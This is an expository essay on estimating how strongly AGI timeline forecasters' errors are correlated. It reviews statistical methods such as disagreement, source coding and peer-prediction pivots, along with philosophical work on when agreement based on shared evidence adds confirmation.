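Economists face the same problem when they use disagreement between forecasters to measure uncertainty. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) split forecast errors into common and individual shocks, and showed that uncertainty equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance they expect from future common shocks. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for probabilities as well as single numbers.

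For AGI, let $V$ be the variance of a typical forecaster's own distribution in log-years and $D$ the variance of the forecasters' medians. The common part is then $V - D$, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{D}{V}.$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a value for $V$. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports when the superforecasters expected an AI to pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Their median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Counted from October 2022, this is a standard deviation of about 0.63 in log-years, so $V$ is about 0.40. If the superforecasters' medians had a standard deviation of 0.4, $\rho$ would be 1 − 0.16/0.40, or 0.6.

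This method assumes that the forecasters' intervals reflect their real uncertainty. If that uncertainty were 50% larger than their intervals imply, the same disagreement would give a $\rho$ of 0.82. The method can only detect common error that forecasters have allowed for in their intervals, so it misses any shared mistake that none of them suspects. Forecasters who interpret the question differently will also disagree more, which makes $\rho$ look too low.

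Lahiri and Sheng conclude that how reliably disagreement among forecasters can stand in for uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead the forecasters look. AGI forecasts often look decades ahead.

### Coding the sources in written reasons

When forecasters explain their forecasts, an analyst can list the sources each person relied on and measure how much the lists overlap.

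To turn overlap into a correlation, the analyst needs a theory of why experts agree. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) assume that each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or economic indicators, plus random error. The correlation between two experts depends on how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how large the random errors are.

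Their formula also works for errors. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ list the weights that forecaster $i$ puts on each source, let $\mathbf{S}$ hold the variances and covariances of the sources' errors, and let $v_i$ be the variance of the forecaster's private error. Then

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{w}_j}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{w}_i + v_i)(\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{w}_j + v_j)}}.$$

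Counting shared citations can overstate or understate how much forecasts overlap. Two people with identical sources can still disagree. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. All 13 had the same five pieces of information, yet their forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.60.

Two people with no source in common can still make the same error. If Ben relies only on METR's chart, Carla relies only on the revenue of AI companies, and the errors in those two sources correlate at 0.6, then Ben's and Carla's errors also correlate at 0.6. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts' opinions usually depends more on the correlation between cues than on how similarly the experts weight them. They simulated thousands of experts who weighted eight moderately correlated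 cues in different ways. The similarity of the weights varied widely from pair to pair, but the correlation between the experts' opinions didn't change much.

They also tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who judged the worth of unnamed professionals from a few statistics:

| Statistics shown | Average correlation between statistics | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed |
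|---|---|---|---|
| Five on batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Four on batters | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four on batters | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five on pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions are close, but Broomell and Budescu inferred the judges' weights and random error from the same kind of judgements whose correlation they were predicting. Someone coding AGI forecasts would have to guess the weights from prose. The second row shows that the weights can matter, because its statistics were less correlated than those in the first row, yet the judges agreed more.

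These are correlations between opinions, which are partly due to the truth. If $r$ is the correlation between two judges' opinions and $a$ is each judge's correlation with the truth, the correlation that remains after removing the truth is

$$\frac{r - a^2}{1 - a^2}.$$

If the *Time* forecasts had each correlated at 0.5 with the truth, the correlation between them would fall from 0.60 to 0.47 after controlling for the truth. Broomell and Budescu report that, in their model, the correlation between judges was always at least halfway between the lowest value their accuracy allowed and 1. This result is weaker than it sounds, because conditionally independent judges would be exactly halfway, but most of the cases in the model were well above that.

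Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and these summaries are suitable for coding. According to Hadshar, teams that expected AGI sooner pointed to recent progress and scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to its size, data and computing power. Teams that expected it later mentioned a shortage of training data, diminishing returns and the poor record of earlier predictions.

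An analyst would have to record how forecasters used a source as well as whether they mentioned it. Some XPT forecasters cited recent progress as a reason for short timelines, while others answered that this gave too much weight to the recent past. One argument for longer timelines was that Metaculus is too optimistic about AI. Anyone who moved away from Metaculus for that reason still depends on it, with a negative weight. The summaries also describe teams, so an analyst can't always tell which member relied on which source.

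People may also cite a source they found after they were persuaded, or leave out the one that persuaded them, as some who answered "myself" in Clarke's deference survey may have done. Copied mistakes can reveal more about a forecaster's sources than citations do. For example, a forecaster who repeats TechBullion's wrong median for AI Impacts' 2023 survey has probably relied on a press summary.

Logging what people read avoids relying on their memory. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang used records from Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. The records showed how much public information each user viewed before forecasting. Users who viewed more of it put less weight on what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all users' forecasts became less so. An AGI forecasting platform could keep similar records, though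 it would miss what its users read elsewhere.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, asked people for their own estimate and their guess at the average estimate of everyone else. People know that the others have the shared evidence but don't know what else the others have seen, so their guesses at the average stay closer to the shared evidence than their own estimates do.

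Suppose AGI is 20 years away. Every forecaster has read a report that points to AGI in 10 years, and each also has private evidence of equal strength, which averages 20 years across forecasters. The average forecast is then 15 years. A forecaster who says 15 will expect the others to have read the same report and, with no better estimate, will guess that their private evidence points to 15 years. On average, forecasters will therefore predict that the others say 12.5 years.

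The gap between 15 and 12.5 indicates which way the report has pulled the forecasts. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* adds that gap to the average once:

$$\text{minimal pivot} = \bar f + (\bar f - \bar g),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average forecast and $\bar g$ the average guess about others. This gives 17.5 years. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds the gap twice and gets 20. The correct multiple is $1/(pw)$, where $p$ is the proportion of people with private evidence and $w$ is the weight they give it. Nobody knows $p$ or $w$ in practice. If each forecaster had given the private evidence a weight of only a quarter, the average forecast would be 12.5 years, the minimal pivot 14.4 and the neutral pivot 16.3.

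Rilling proves that, in this model, adding up to twice the gap never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the plain average, but adding more than that can.

The same two questions can also yield a value for $\rho$. If everyone has private evidence of the same quality, people who forecast one year later than others should guess a peer average $w$ years later. An analyst can estimate $w$ as the slope of a line fitted to people's guesses plotted against their forecasts. In this model the error correlation is $1 - w$, so a slope of 0.4 would imply a $\rho$ of 0.6. The second question avoids the obstacle because its answers depend on the shared evidence differently than the forecasts do.

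People may not answer as the model assumes. Someone who thinks everybody agrees with them will give a slope near 1, which looks like no overlap. Rilling accepts that people can't perfectly separate what they alone know from what everyone knows.

Several related methods use the same two answers. The *surprising overshoot* method, which Rilling credits to Peker, finds the share of people whose guess about the others exceeds the actual average forecast. If that share is 30%, the method's estimate is the 70th percentile of the forecasts. *Knowledge weighting*, from Palley and Satopää, uses the two answers to weight each forecaster separately. Rilling compared these methods on 12 datasets. The results for seven of them appear below as root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

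| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 394 | 403 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 8.17 | 8.29 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone sees separate extra flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.28 | 5.28 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, some people see separate extra flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 10.03 | 9.92 | 9.36 |
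| Biased coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.67 | 8.09 | 8.54 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.431 |
| General knowledge, fifth difficulty level | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.422 |

The neutral pivot had a lower error than the plain average on all 12 datasets and was the best method on eight. In hindsight, the ideal correction was more than twice the gap on nine datasets and more than five times the gap on six, so the pivots mostly corrected too little.

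The fifth row matters most for AGI. In that row, the better-informed people all saw the same extra flips, and no method beat the plain average by a statistically significant margin. AGI forecasters may be in a similar position, because outsiders read the public reports while colleagues inside a laboratory also see the same unreleased systems. Pivoting removes the error in what everyone knows only if the errors in private evidence average out. If the private evidence also has a common error, pivoting moves the estimate towards that error.

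Pivoting may also help less for the early years of an arrival distribution, when the probability can be near 0. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped most when the coin's chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. XPT superforecasters, for example, gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

*Peer prediction* scores forecasters using their peers' forecasts when no outcomes are available. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) gives high scorers more weight and cites evidence that such scores correlate with accuracy. But shared evidence could make a score misleading if it rewards agreement. In the earlier pool of four, the three chart users would raise one another's scores, and the independent forecaster would look like the worst of the four.

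The XPT used a related idea, *reciprocal scoring*, to motivate participants on questions about the distant future. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. These predictions might help to measure overlap, but the reward could also increase it by giving forecasters with unusual views a reason to report the common view instead.

### Comparing revisions after the same news

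After a major event such as the release of ChatGPT, an analyst can compare how far each forecaster moved. In the common-error model the truth hasn't changed, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$x_i^{\text{after}} - x_i^{\text{before}} = \Delta c + \Delta e_i.$$

When all forecasters move their estimates together, their common error changes, but it may grow or shrink. Suppose ten forecasters respond to the same news by cutting their medians from 20 years to 12. This removes their common error if AGI is 12 years away, but creates one if AGI is 20 years away. Tracking these movements also can't reveal a common error that stayed the same.

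Forecast revisions are more useful for finding out which sources each forecaster relies on. A correction to a source is ideal, because it changes the source without changing anything about AI. If a correction to METR's chart moved the date it implies by 12 months, and Ben then moved his forecast by 6 months while Dan left his unchanged, Ben probably gives the chart about half his weight and Dan gives it none. The analyst can use those weights in source coding. METR's fix in March 2026 was probably too small to reveal them.

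The XPT shows how differently groups can react to discussion. According to Hadshar, the standard deviation of forecasters' medians for the four-test question fell by 38% among superforecasters over the tournament and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts, though only five experts answered it.

A 38% fall in the standard deviation means a 62% fall in the variance. Suppose half of each superforecaster's error variance was common at the start and discussion removed only private error. Then $\rho$ rose from 0.5 to 0.73, even though the typical forecast became more accurate. The same convergence could have occurred if the superforecasters settled on a mistaken argument, in which case $\rho$ also rose but their forecasts may have become worse.

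Comparing forecasts from before and after an event also requires asking the same question both times. The XPT forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and a follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while those in the follow-up gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The lower figure is unlikely to mean that ChatGPT made them expect AGI later, because the follow-up defined AGI by cheap systems that fully replace human labour, had more than twice as many superforecasters, and offered no reward for accuracy.

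### Errors on AI questions with known answers

Shorter-term questions about AI resolve before AGI arrives, so an analyst can directly measure how forecasters' errors on them correlate. The XPT and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are good sources for this because their participants were also asked about AGI.

The usual correlation coefficient is the wrong tool, because it measures errors from their average. Suppose Ben underestimates AI progress on four questions by 3, 2, 3 and 2 units, and Carla underestimates it by 2, 3, 2 and 3. Their ordinary correlation is −1, as if their errors cancelled out, although both were too low every time. Measuring errors from zero instead gives

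$$\frac{\sum_k \varepsilon_{1k}\,\varepsilon_{2k}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \varepsilon_{1k}^2 \, \sum_k \varepsilon_{2k}^2}} = \frac{24}{26} = 0.92.$$

This keeps the shared bias, which matters most for a single event. Todd's comparison of predictions with recent progress suggests this bias may be large.

There may also be fewer independent questions than it seems. XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so the surge in language models that followed ChatGPT could have caused errors in many of their AI forecasts at once. If one surprise decided twenty questions, together they provide little more evidence than a single question. Even with 20 unrelated surprises, an ordinary correlation estimated at 0.6 for one pair would have a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.82. Averaging over many pairs doesn't solve this, because all the pairs faced the same surprises.

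Comparing errors within and across the XPT's teams could help separate the effect of shared evidence from that of surprises, since everyone faced the same surprises but only teammates shared the same discussions. If teammates' errors correlate at 0.7 and those of people in different teams at 0.5, the difference roughly measures how much team discussion added to the correlation, provided the teams were otherwise alike. It doesn't include the effect of anything that all the teams had read.

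Such correlations may not carry over well to AGI. AGI questions run for much longer, which allows more common shocks and should raise $\rho$. They also require forecasters to judge what counts as AGI, which may add private error and lower $\rho$. According to Hadshar, there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI, the distant future or unprecedented events. The same doubt applies to their error correlations.

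Errors in forecasting a model's inputs might carry over better. Hadshar put XPT forecasts for some inputs into Cotra's compute-anchor model and got a 20% chance that enough computing power for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%. Inputs such as the price of computing will become known well before AGI arrives, so an analyst could measure how forecasters' errors on them correlate and work out the effect on the AGI date. But Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation a transformative AI needs. If that estimate is wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction, and checking the inputs that become known before AGI won't reveal the error.

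### Asking for the correlation directly

If measurements fail, a pooler can ask people who know the field to judge how strongly the forecasters' errors correlate. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting such judgements in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and the easiest for people to use, and it gave less varied answers. Experience with the variables helped somewhat, as did training, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could improve them further. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging over more people also helps, with diminishing returns.

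A second method might ask how likely it is that two forecasters err in the same direction. If their errors are normal and average zero, a chance $q$ corresponds to

$$\rho = \sin\left[\pi\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right].$$

An answer of 70% implies a correlation of 0.59. Somebody who had directly said 0.8 could then reconsider, or average the two.

The experiments measured accuracy, so they used correlations that experimenters could check. Nobody has had practice or feedback in judging errors in AGI dates. The people best placed to estimate $\rho$ also tend to be in the same circles as the forecasters. If they all overlook the same shared assumption, averaging their estimates won't correct for it.

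Correlations estimated separately for each pair of forecasters can also contradict each other. If Ben's errors correlate at 0.9 with Carla's, and Carla's correlate at 0.9 with Dan's, the correlation between Ben's and Dan's can't be below 0.62, so an estimate of 0.2 for that pair is inconsistent with the other two.

### Three forecasts coded by source

Suppose Ben gives a median of 6 years until AGI, Carla 8 and Dan 20, and all three have published their reasons. An analyst reads these and estimates how much each forecast depends on each source:

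| | METR's chart | Compute-anchor report | AI company revenue | Private evidence and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Carla | 40% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Dan | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

For simplicity, each column's error has a variance of 1, and the private errors are unrelated to any other error. If the errors in the three public sources are also unrelated to each other, Ben and Carla share only the chart's error, and the covariance of their errors is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The variance of Ben's error is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38 and Carla's is 0.34, so the correlation is 0.20/√(0.38 × 0.34) = 0.56.

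The errors in the public sources are probably correlated, since each source could mislead people who assume that recent trends will continue. The analyst therefore repeats the calculation with an error correlation of 0.5.

| Pair | Public sources' errors unrelated | Public sources' errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Carla and Dan | 0 | 0.36 |
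| Average | 0.26 | 0.52 |

A second analyst reads Ben's reasons and decides he mentioned the compute-anchor report only in passing. Moving the report's 20% to METR's chart changes the averages to 0.21 and 0.48. The analysts' disagreement matters much less than the assumption about the public sources' errors.

Ben, Carla and Dan would also all be wrong if something unforeseeable happened, such as a war over chips, and no coding of their reasons can measure that. If such events account for a share $h$ of each forecaster's error variance, the total correlation is

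$$\rho = h + (1-h)\,\rho_{\text{sources}}.$$

The analyst has to choose $h$ by judgement. If $h$ ranges from 20% to 50%, the lowest average becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.37 and the highest becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76.

The analyst should report this as "$\rho$ between about 0.4 and 0.8", together with the assumptions about $h$ and the public sources that produced it. More decimal places would suggest more precision than the coding has. The range isn't a confidence interval, because it doesn't come from sampling, and there is no particular reason to favor its midpoint.

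If the three are about equally accurate, they are worth between 1.2 and 1.7 independent forecasters. With an error standard deviation of 0.8 for each, their plain average in log-years has a median of 9.9 years:

| Average correlation | 80% interval, years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5–18 |
| 0.4 | 4.5–22 |
| 0.8 | 3.8–26 |

If the coding table is published with the result, a reader who thinks Dan relied on METR's chart without saying so can change Dan's row and recalculate.

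## Whether agreement based on the same evidence confirms anything

Suppose Ben and Carla both expect AGI by 2040 and both rely mainly on METR's chart. Carla may have copied Ben, or she may have checked his reasoning and found nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about when a second opinion like hers should make anyone more confident. Much of the dispute depends on what Carla would have said if Ben had been wrong.

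### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes and are therefore exactly as reliable. If every reliable person deserves some weight, each new convert makes the guru's view more credible, which seems absurd.

Goldman's argument against counting the followers has four steps:

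1. Someone's belief supports a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false.
2. If a novice already knows that $X$ believes the claim $H$, then learning that $Y$ believes it too should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})}.$$

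3. A mere follower is as likely to follow $X$ into a false belief as into a true one.
4. The ratio is therefore 1, and the follower's belief adds nothing.

Someone who adopts only some of the guru's beliefs, whether 80% or 40%, still adds no evidence, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false beliefs.

Step 3 describes only one kind of believer, so second opinions can still be useful. Carla's agreement counts if she is more likely to agree with Ben when he is right than when he is wrong. She might have reached her view separately, for example by running her own experiment. Or she might have listened to Ben's reasons, thought of objections he hadn't considered, and found that the objections failed. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists who criticise one another. Even so, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members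 are more reliable or more independent.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts should assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field are often influenced by a third person even if neither influences the other.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese overview of the debate, explain that Coady disputes step 3. The probabilities in Goldman's ratio describe what the novice believes, and the novice may not know how good $X$ is. If $Y$ chose $X$ with some care, the choice is evidence that $X$ is worth following. In Coady's example, people who trust a certain meteorologist may be poor at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists.

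For example, suppose a listener thinks Ben is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. The listener gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, then raises it to 70% when Ben says it will happen. Next the listener learns that Carla, who follows 80% of the experts she encounters but only 40% of the guessers, follows Ben. Ben is now twice as likely to be an expert as a guesser, and the probability of AGI by 2040 rises to 77%. A second follower who chose separately and equally well would raise it to 82%.

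The probability can't pass 90% however many such followers Ben has, because that is the probability his word would justify if we were certain he was an expert. His followers' agreement is evidence that he is an expert, but it adds no other evidence about AGI. Similarly, the many people who named Ajeya Cotra in Clarke's deference survey may have given a pooler a reason to trust her forecast, but not a reason to use a narrower distribution than hers.

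Followers also seldom choose separately. Coady finds some truth in Goldman's principle in economists' work on *information cascades*. Suppose people choose in turn between two answers. Each has a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time and can see the earlier choices. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should join them even if her own hint points the other way, since two hints outweigh one. Everybody after her is in the same position, so their choices reveal nothing about their hints. A hundred people who agree in this way provide only two hints' worth of evidence, which makes their answer 80% likely to be right. A commenter under Clarke's post on deference quotes Anderson and Holt (1998), who found that cascades developed consistently in the laboratory. In some of them, misleading early hints led people to the wrong answer, and better hints later did not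 correct the error.

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* reconstructs her argument using a logic exam in which one student copies another's answer. Lackey limits the question to *epistemic peers*, people with equal evidence and equal ability. If the copier first checked the answer, or checked that the other student was good at logic, the copier's agreement adds some support. If the copier checked nothing, the copier was irrational and isn't a peer, so there is already a reason to ignore the copied answer. Lackey concludes that in both cases we can do without the principle that dependent opinions don't count, which the philosopher Adam Elga had called "completely uncontroversial".

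Lackey also considers people who depend only partly on a source. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with two specialists who separately read the same new book and accept its main claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one, because each specialist applied expertise when reading the book.

### Agreement that was predictable in advance

Barnett replies to Lackey with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. There are two quick methods of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and the other from its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female. Millions use the second and judge it to be male. An onlooker should still think the chances are even, because the second method gives the same result for this chicken however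 many people use it.

AGI forecasters can rely on the same evidence without having met. If they all use the same compute-anchor model with the same inputs, their agreement provides only as much evidence as applying the model once.

Barnett's test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second in advance. If they could have done so with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose a student gets five-sixths of the answers right, and a classmate gives the same answer to one question:

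| What the classmate does | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 83% |
| Checks each answer but never changes one | 83% |
| Checks each answer and corrects half the mistakes | 91% |
| Works separately and is equally reliable | 96% |

The second row matters for forecasting. A reviewer who always ends up agreeing adds nothing, however long the review takes.

This test also settles part of the disagreement between Goldman and Coady. When Carla adopts Ben's date, she reveals that she trusts him, which is useful to a listener who didn't know that. A listener who already knew could have predicted that she would adopt it, so her agreement adds nothing more.

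An opinion can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die before each question, writes the opposite of a classmate's answer if it lands on six, and copies the answer otherwise. The student is right 72% of the time, and nobody can be sure in advance what the student will write. But the die is as likely to land on six when the classmate is right as when the classmate is wrong, so Goldman's ratio is 1. Goldman's ratio is the more general test, but Barnett's question is often easier to answer.

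Another of Barnett's students asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is independently right five-sixths of the time, the student is right 93% of the time, more often than any one friend. But anyone who has already heard from all three friends learns nothing from the student. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who averages other people's AGI dates could be the most accurate person in a pool and still deserve no extra weight in it.

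### Faulty evidence and faulty reading

A forecast based on a chart can be wrong because the chart is misleading or because the forecaster misread it. In the earlier model of common and private error, a fault in the chart is a common error, while misreadings are mostly private. A second reader can help only with mistakes they might have noticed.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that METR's chart is misleading and an independent 10% chance that Ben has miscalculated. For simplicity, assume that either problem would make his claim about 2040 false. The claim then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being true. Now suppose other people agree with him.

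- *A copyist* repeats the claim without looking at anything.
- *A critic who checked the calculation* would have found four out of five miscalculations, but takes the chart as given.
- *A critic who would have dissented* had the claim been wrong would have done so four times out of five, whether the fault was in the calculation or the chart.

Assume that neither critic ever objects to a true claim, and that two critics of the same kind miss mistakes independently of each other.

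| Who agrees with Ben | One such person | Two such people |
|---|---|---|
| A copyist | 72% | 72% |
| A critic who checked the calculation | 78% | 80% |
| A critic who would have dissented | 93% | 98% |

No number of people checking the calculation can raise the probability above 80%, because the chart still has a 20% chance of being misleading. Changing that 20% requires evidence from outside the chart. In one real case, METR's penalty on steep curves made the horizons of strong models too long. A thousand people could have extended the published trend correctly without noticing this error, which someone could have found by refitting the curves to the task results.

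Forecasters who look at the same chart must still decide which time horizon would amount to AGI and whether the trend will last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field, observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If so, misreading the evidence may be a large part of each forecaster's error, and agreement among forecasters who share evidence provides some confirmation. If misreading accounts for three-quarters of each forecaster's error variance and everyone's misreadings are unrelated, averaging 20 forecasts removes 71% of the total error variance.

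Averaging forecasts cancels out misreadings of the evidence only when forecasters make different ones. Barnett gives the example of a teacher who explains some topics badly, so the whole class tends to fail the same questions even though nobody copies. Forecasters who learned from one another how to extend a trend could all extend it in the same wrong way.

Jury theorems deal with the same problem. In Condorcet's original theorem, if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) revises the theorem to allow for common causes such as shared evidence. In the revised version, votes are independent only once all the common causes are held fixed. Some sets of common causes mislead most voters, so as the group grows, the majority's chance of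 being right approaches the chance that the common causes aren't misleading, which is less than 100%.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chart is sound. If it is sound, each reader has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and if it is misleading, only a 30% chance. One reader is then right 62% of the time and the majority of 11 readers 75% of the time, but adding more readers never raises this above 80%. Nor can anyone tell from the size of the majority whether the chart is misleading, because in a large crowd about 70% of readers will agree with one another either way.

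*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticizes both sides of a related debate for not estimating how much harm dependence does, and uses jury theorems to try to estimate it. The amount of harm is bound to depend on which common causes influence the voters.

In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. Wright thinks both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they expose a group to more varied criticism. Wright also rejects a purported proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, partly because it equates autonomy with probabilistic independence. For example, if millions of people judge chickens by their strut, each may decide for themselves, but their judgements are not independent.

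### When agreement justifies more confidence than anyone had

Averaging can never make a group more confident than its most confident member. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2016) defends a rule that can. A person who hears somebody else's probability multiplies their own odds by the other person's odds, which amounts to the product rule described earlier with a 50% prior. Two people who each give a claim 60% should both move to 69% after hearing each other. A commenter under Clarke's post points out that deferring to another person by adopting their probability can lower one's own, even if that person thinks the claim is likely. Someone at 80% who defers to a person at 60% drops to 60%. Under the product rule, the same person rises to 86%, because the other person's 60% counts as further evidence for the claim.

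This rule, like any product rule, is correct only if the two people's evidence is conditionally independent. If both got their 60% by correctly reading the same chart, each could have predicted the other's answer, so Goldman's ratio is 1 and both should stay at 60%. Barnett notes that Easwaran and colleagues do not discuss this kind of dependence, and offers his own account to complement theirs.

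Shared evidence doesn't always undermine the rule. Suppose two friends add up the same restaurant bill and each is 90% sure that it comes to more than £100. If their only doubt is about their own arithmetic, and they make mistakes independently, then multiplying the odds is right and both should be almost 99% sure. But if they doubt whether the waiter listed the right dishes, the second addition doesn't reduce that doubt.

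An AGI forecast contains both kinds of doubt, and forecasters rarely say how much of each. If Carla repeats Ben's calculation from the same chart and also says 72%, the product rule combines their forecasts into 87%, but checking the calculation can't justify more than 80%.

### How people treat repeated sources

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes the standard view that dependence makes some of the evidence redundant and leads people to be overconfident. Several experiments have tested whether people notice the redundancy.

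In four experiments for *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil compared agreeing reports that rested on different primary sources with agreeing reports that all rested on a single one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even immediately after they had said that agreement based on independent sources was more believable.

Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suggested more charitably that participants may have doubted that the different primary sources were independent. Two studies with different authors can indeed use the same data. In four further experiments, the illusion appeared when the relation between the sources was unclear. When the experimenters stressed that the data were independent, and measured confidence against a baseline without a consensus, participants gave more weight to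 the independent sources. People can therefore distinguish independent evidence from shared evidence, at least when someone draws attention to the difference.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used a task with a correct answer. Participants estimated an unknown number from four noisy signals. One group saw the four signals themselves. The other saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. If the first signal is 200 and the other three are each 100, the second group sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. Averaging these gives 162.5, while the average of the original signals is 125, because the first signal gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

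Participants in the second group had all the information they needed to undo the averaging, and most could do the arithmetic. Many still double counted the first signal, while others corrected for it. Directing their attention to the underlying signals greatly reduced the error. Readers of AGI forecasts have a harder task because hardly any forecaster publishes the weights behind a date. These experiments suggest that many readers will double count unless somebody shows them which sources the forecasts share.

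### Agreement between forecasting methods

RAND's review finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. It claims that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", but adds that all the methods have significant limitations.

The case for this claim is good. The methods process evidence in different ways, so an arithmetic error in a model would not affect the survey, and a confusing survey question would not affect the market. The shift also appears under several definitions, so one definition is unlikely to be responsible. In the researcher survey, the date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

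RAND's claim also holds with very little independence between forecasters. Researchers and traders all saw ChatGPT, but each had to judge whether it brought AGI closer, and some could have decided that it was a dead end. If they were even slightly more likely to be impressed by real progress than by a dead end, their agreement strengthens the signal, as RAND says.

Agreement based on the same evidence may strengthen a forecast only slightly. Someone who knew that researchers had shortened their timelines after ChatGPT could have guessed that traders would do the same. Suppose a listener thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and that researchers had an 80% chance of shortening their timelines if it is near and a 40% chance if it is far. The researchers' shift then raises the probability that AGI is near to 67%. If the traders' shift were independent evidence of the same strength,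 it would raise that probability to 80%. But suppose that, once researchers have shifted, traders have a 95% chance of following if AGI is near and an 85% chance if it is far. The traders' shift then raises the probability only to 69%.

RAND's other findings support this objection. According to the review, current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and influential models lack independent validation. The review recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might challenge assumptions that current forecasters share.

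Forecasts may also influence the spending that is then used to support them. RAND treats capital investment as a useful signal because investors are making informed bets with their own money, but it also says that models based on computing power increasingly shape investment. If investors spend because a model predicts AGI soon, their spending partly reflects the model's prediction. The spending still buys chips that could make AGI arrive earlier, so an analyst should count the extra computing power, but not treat the spending as confirmation that the model's estimate of the required computing power is right.

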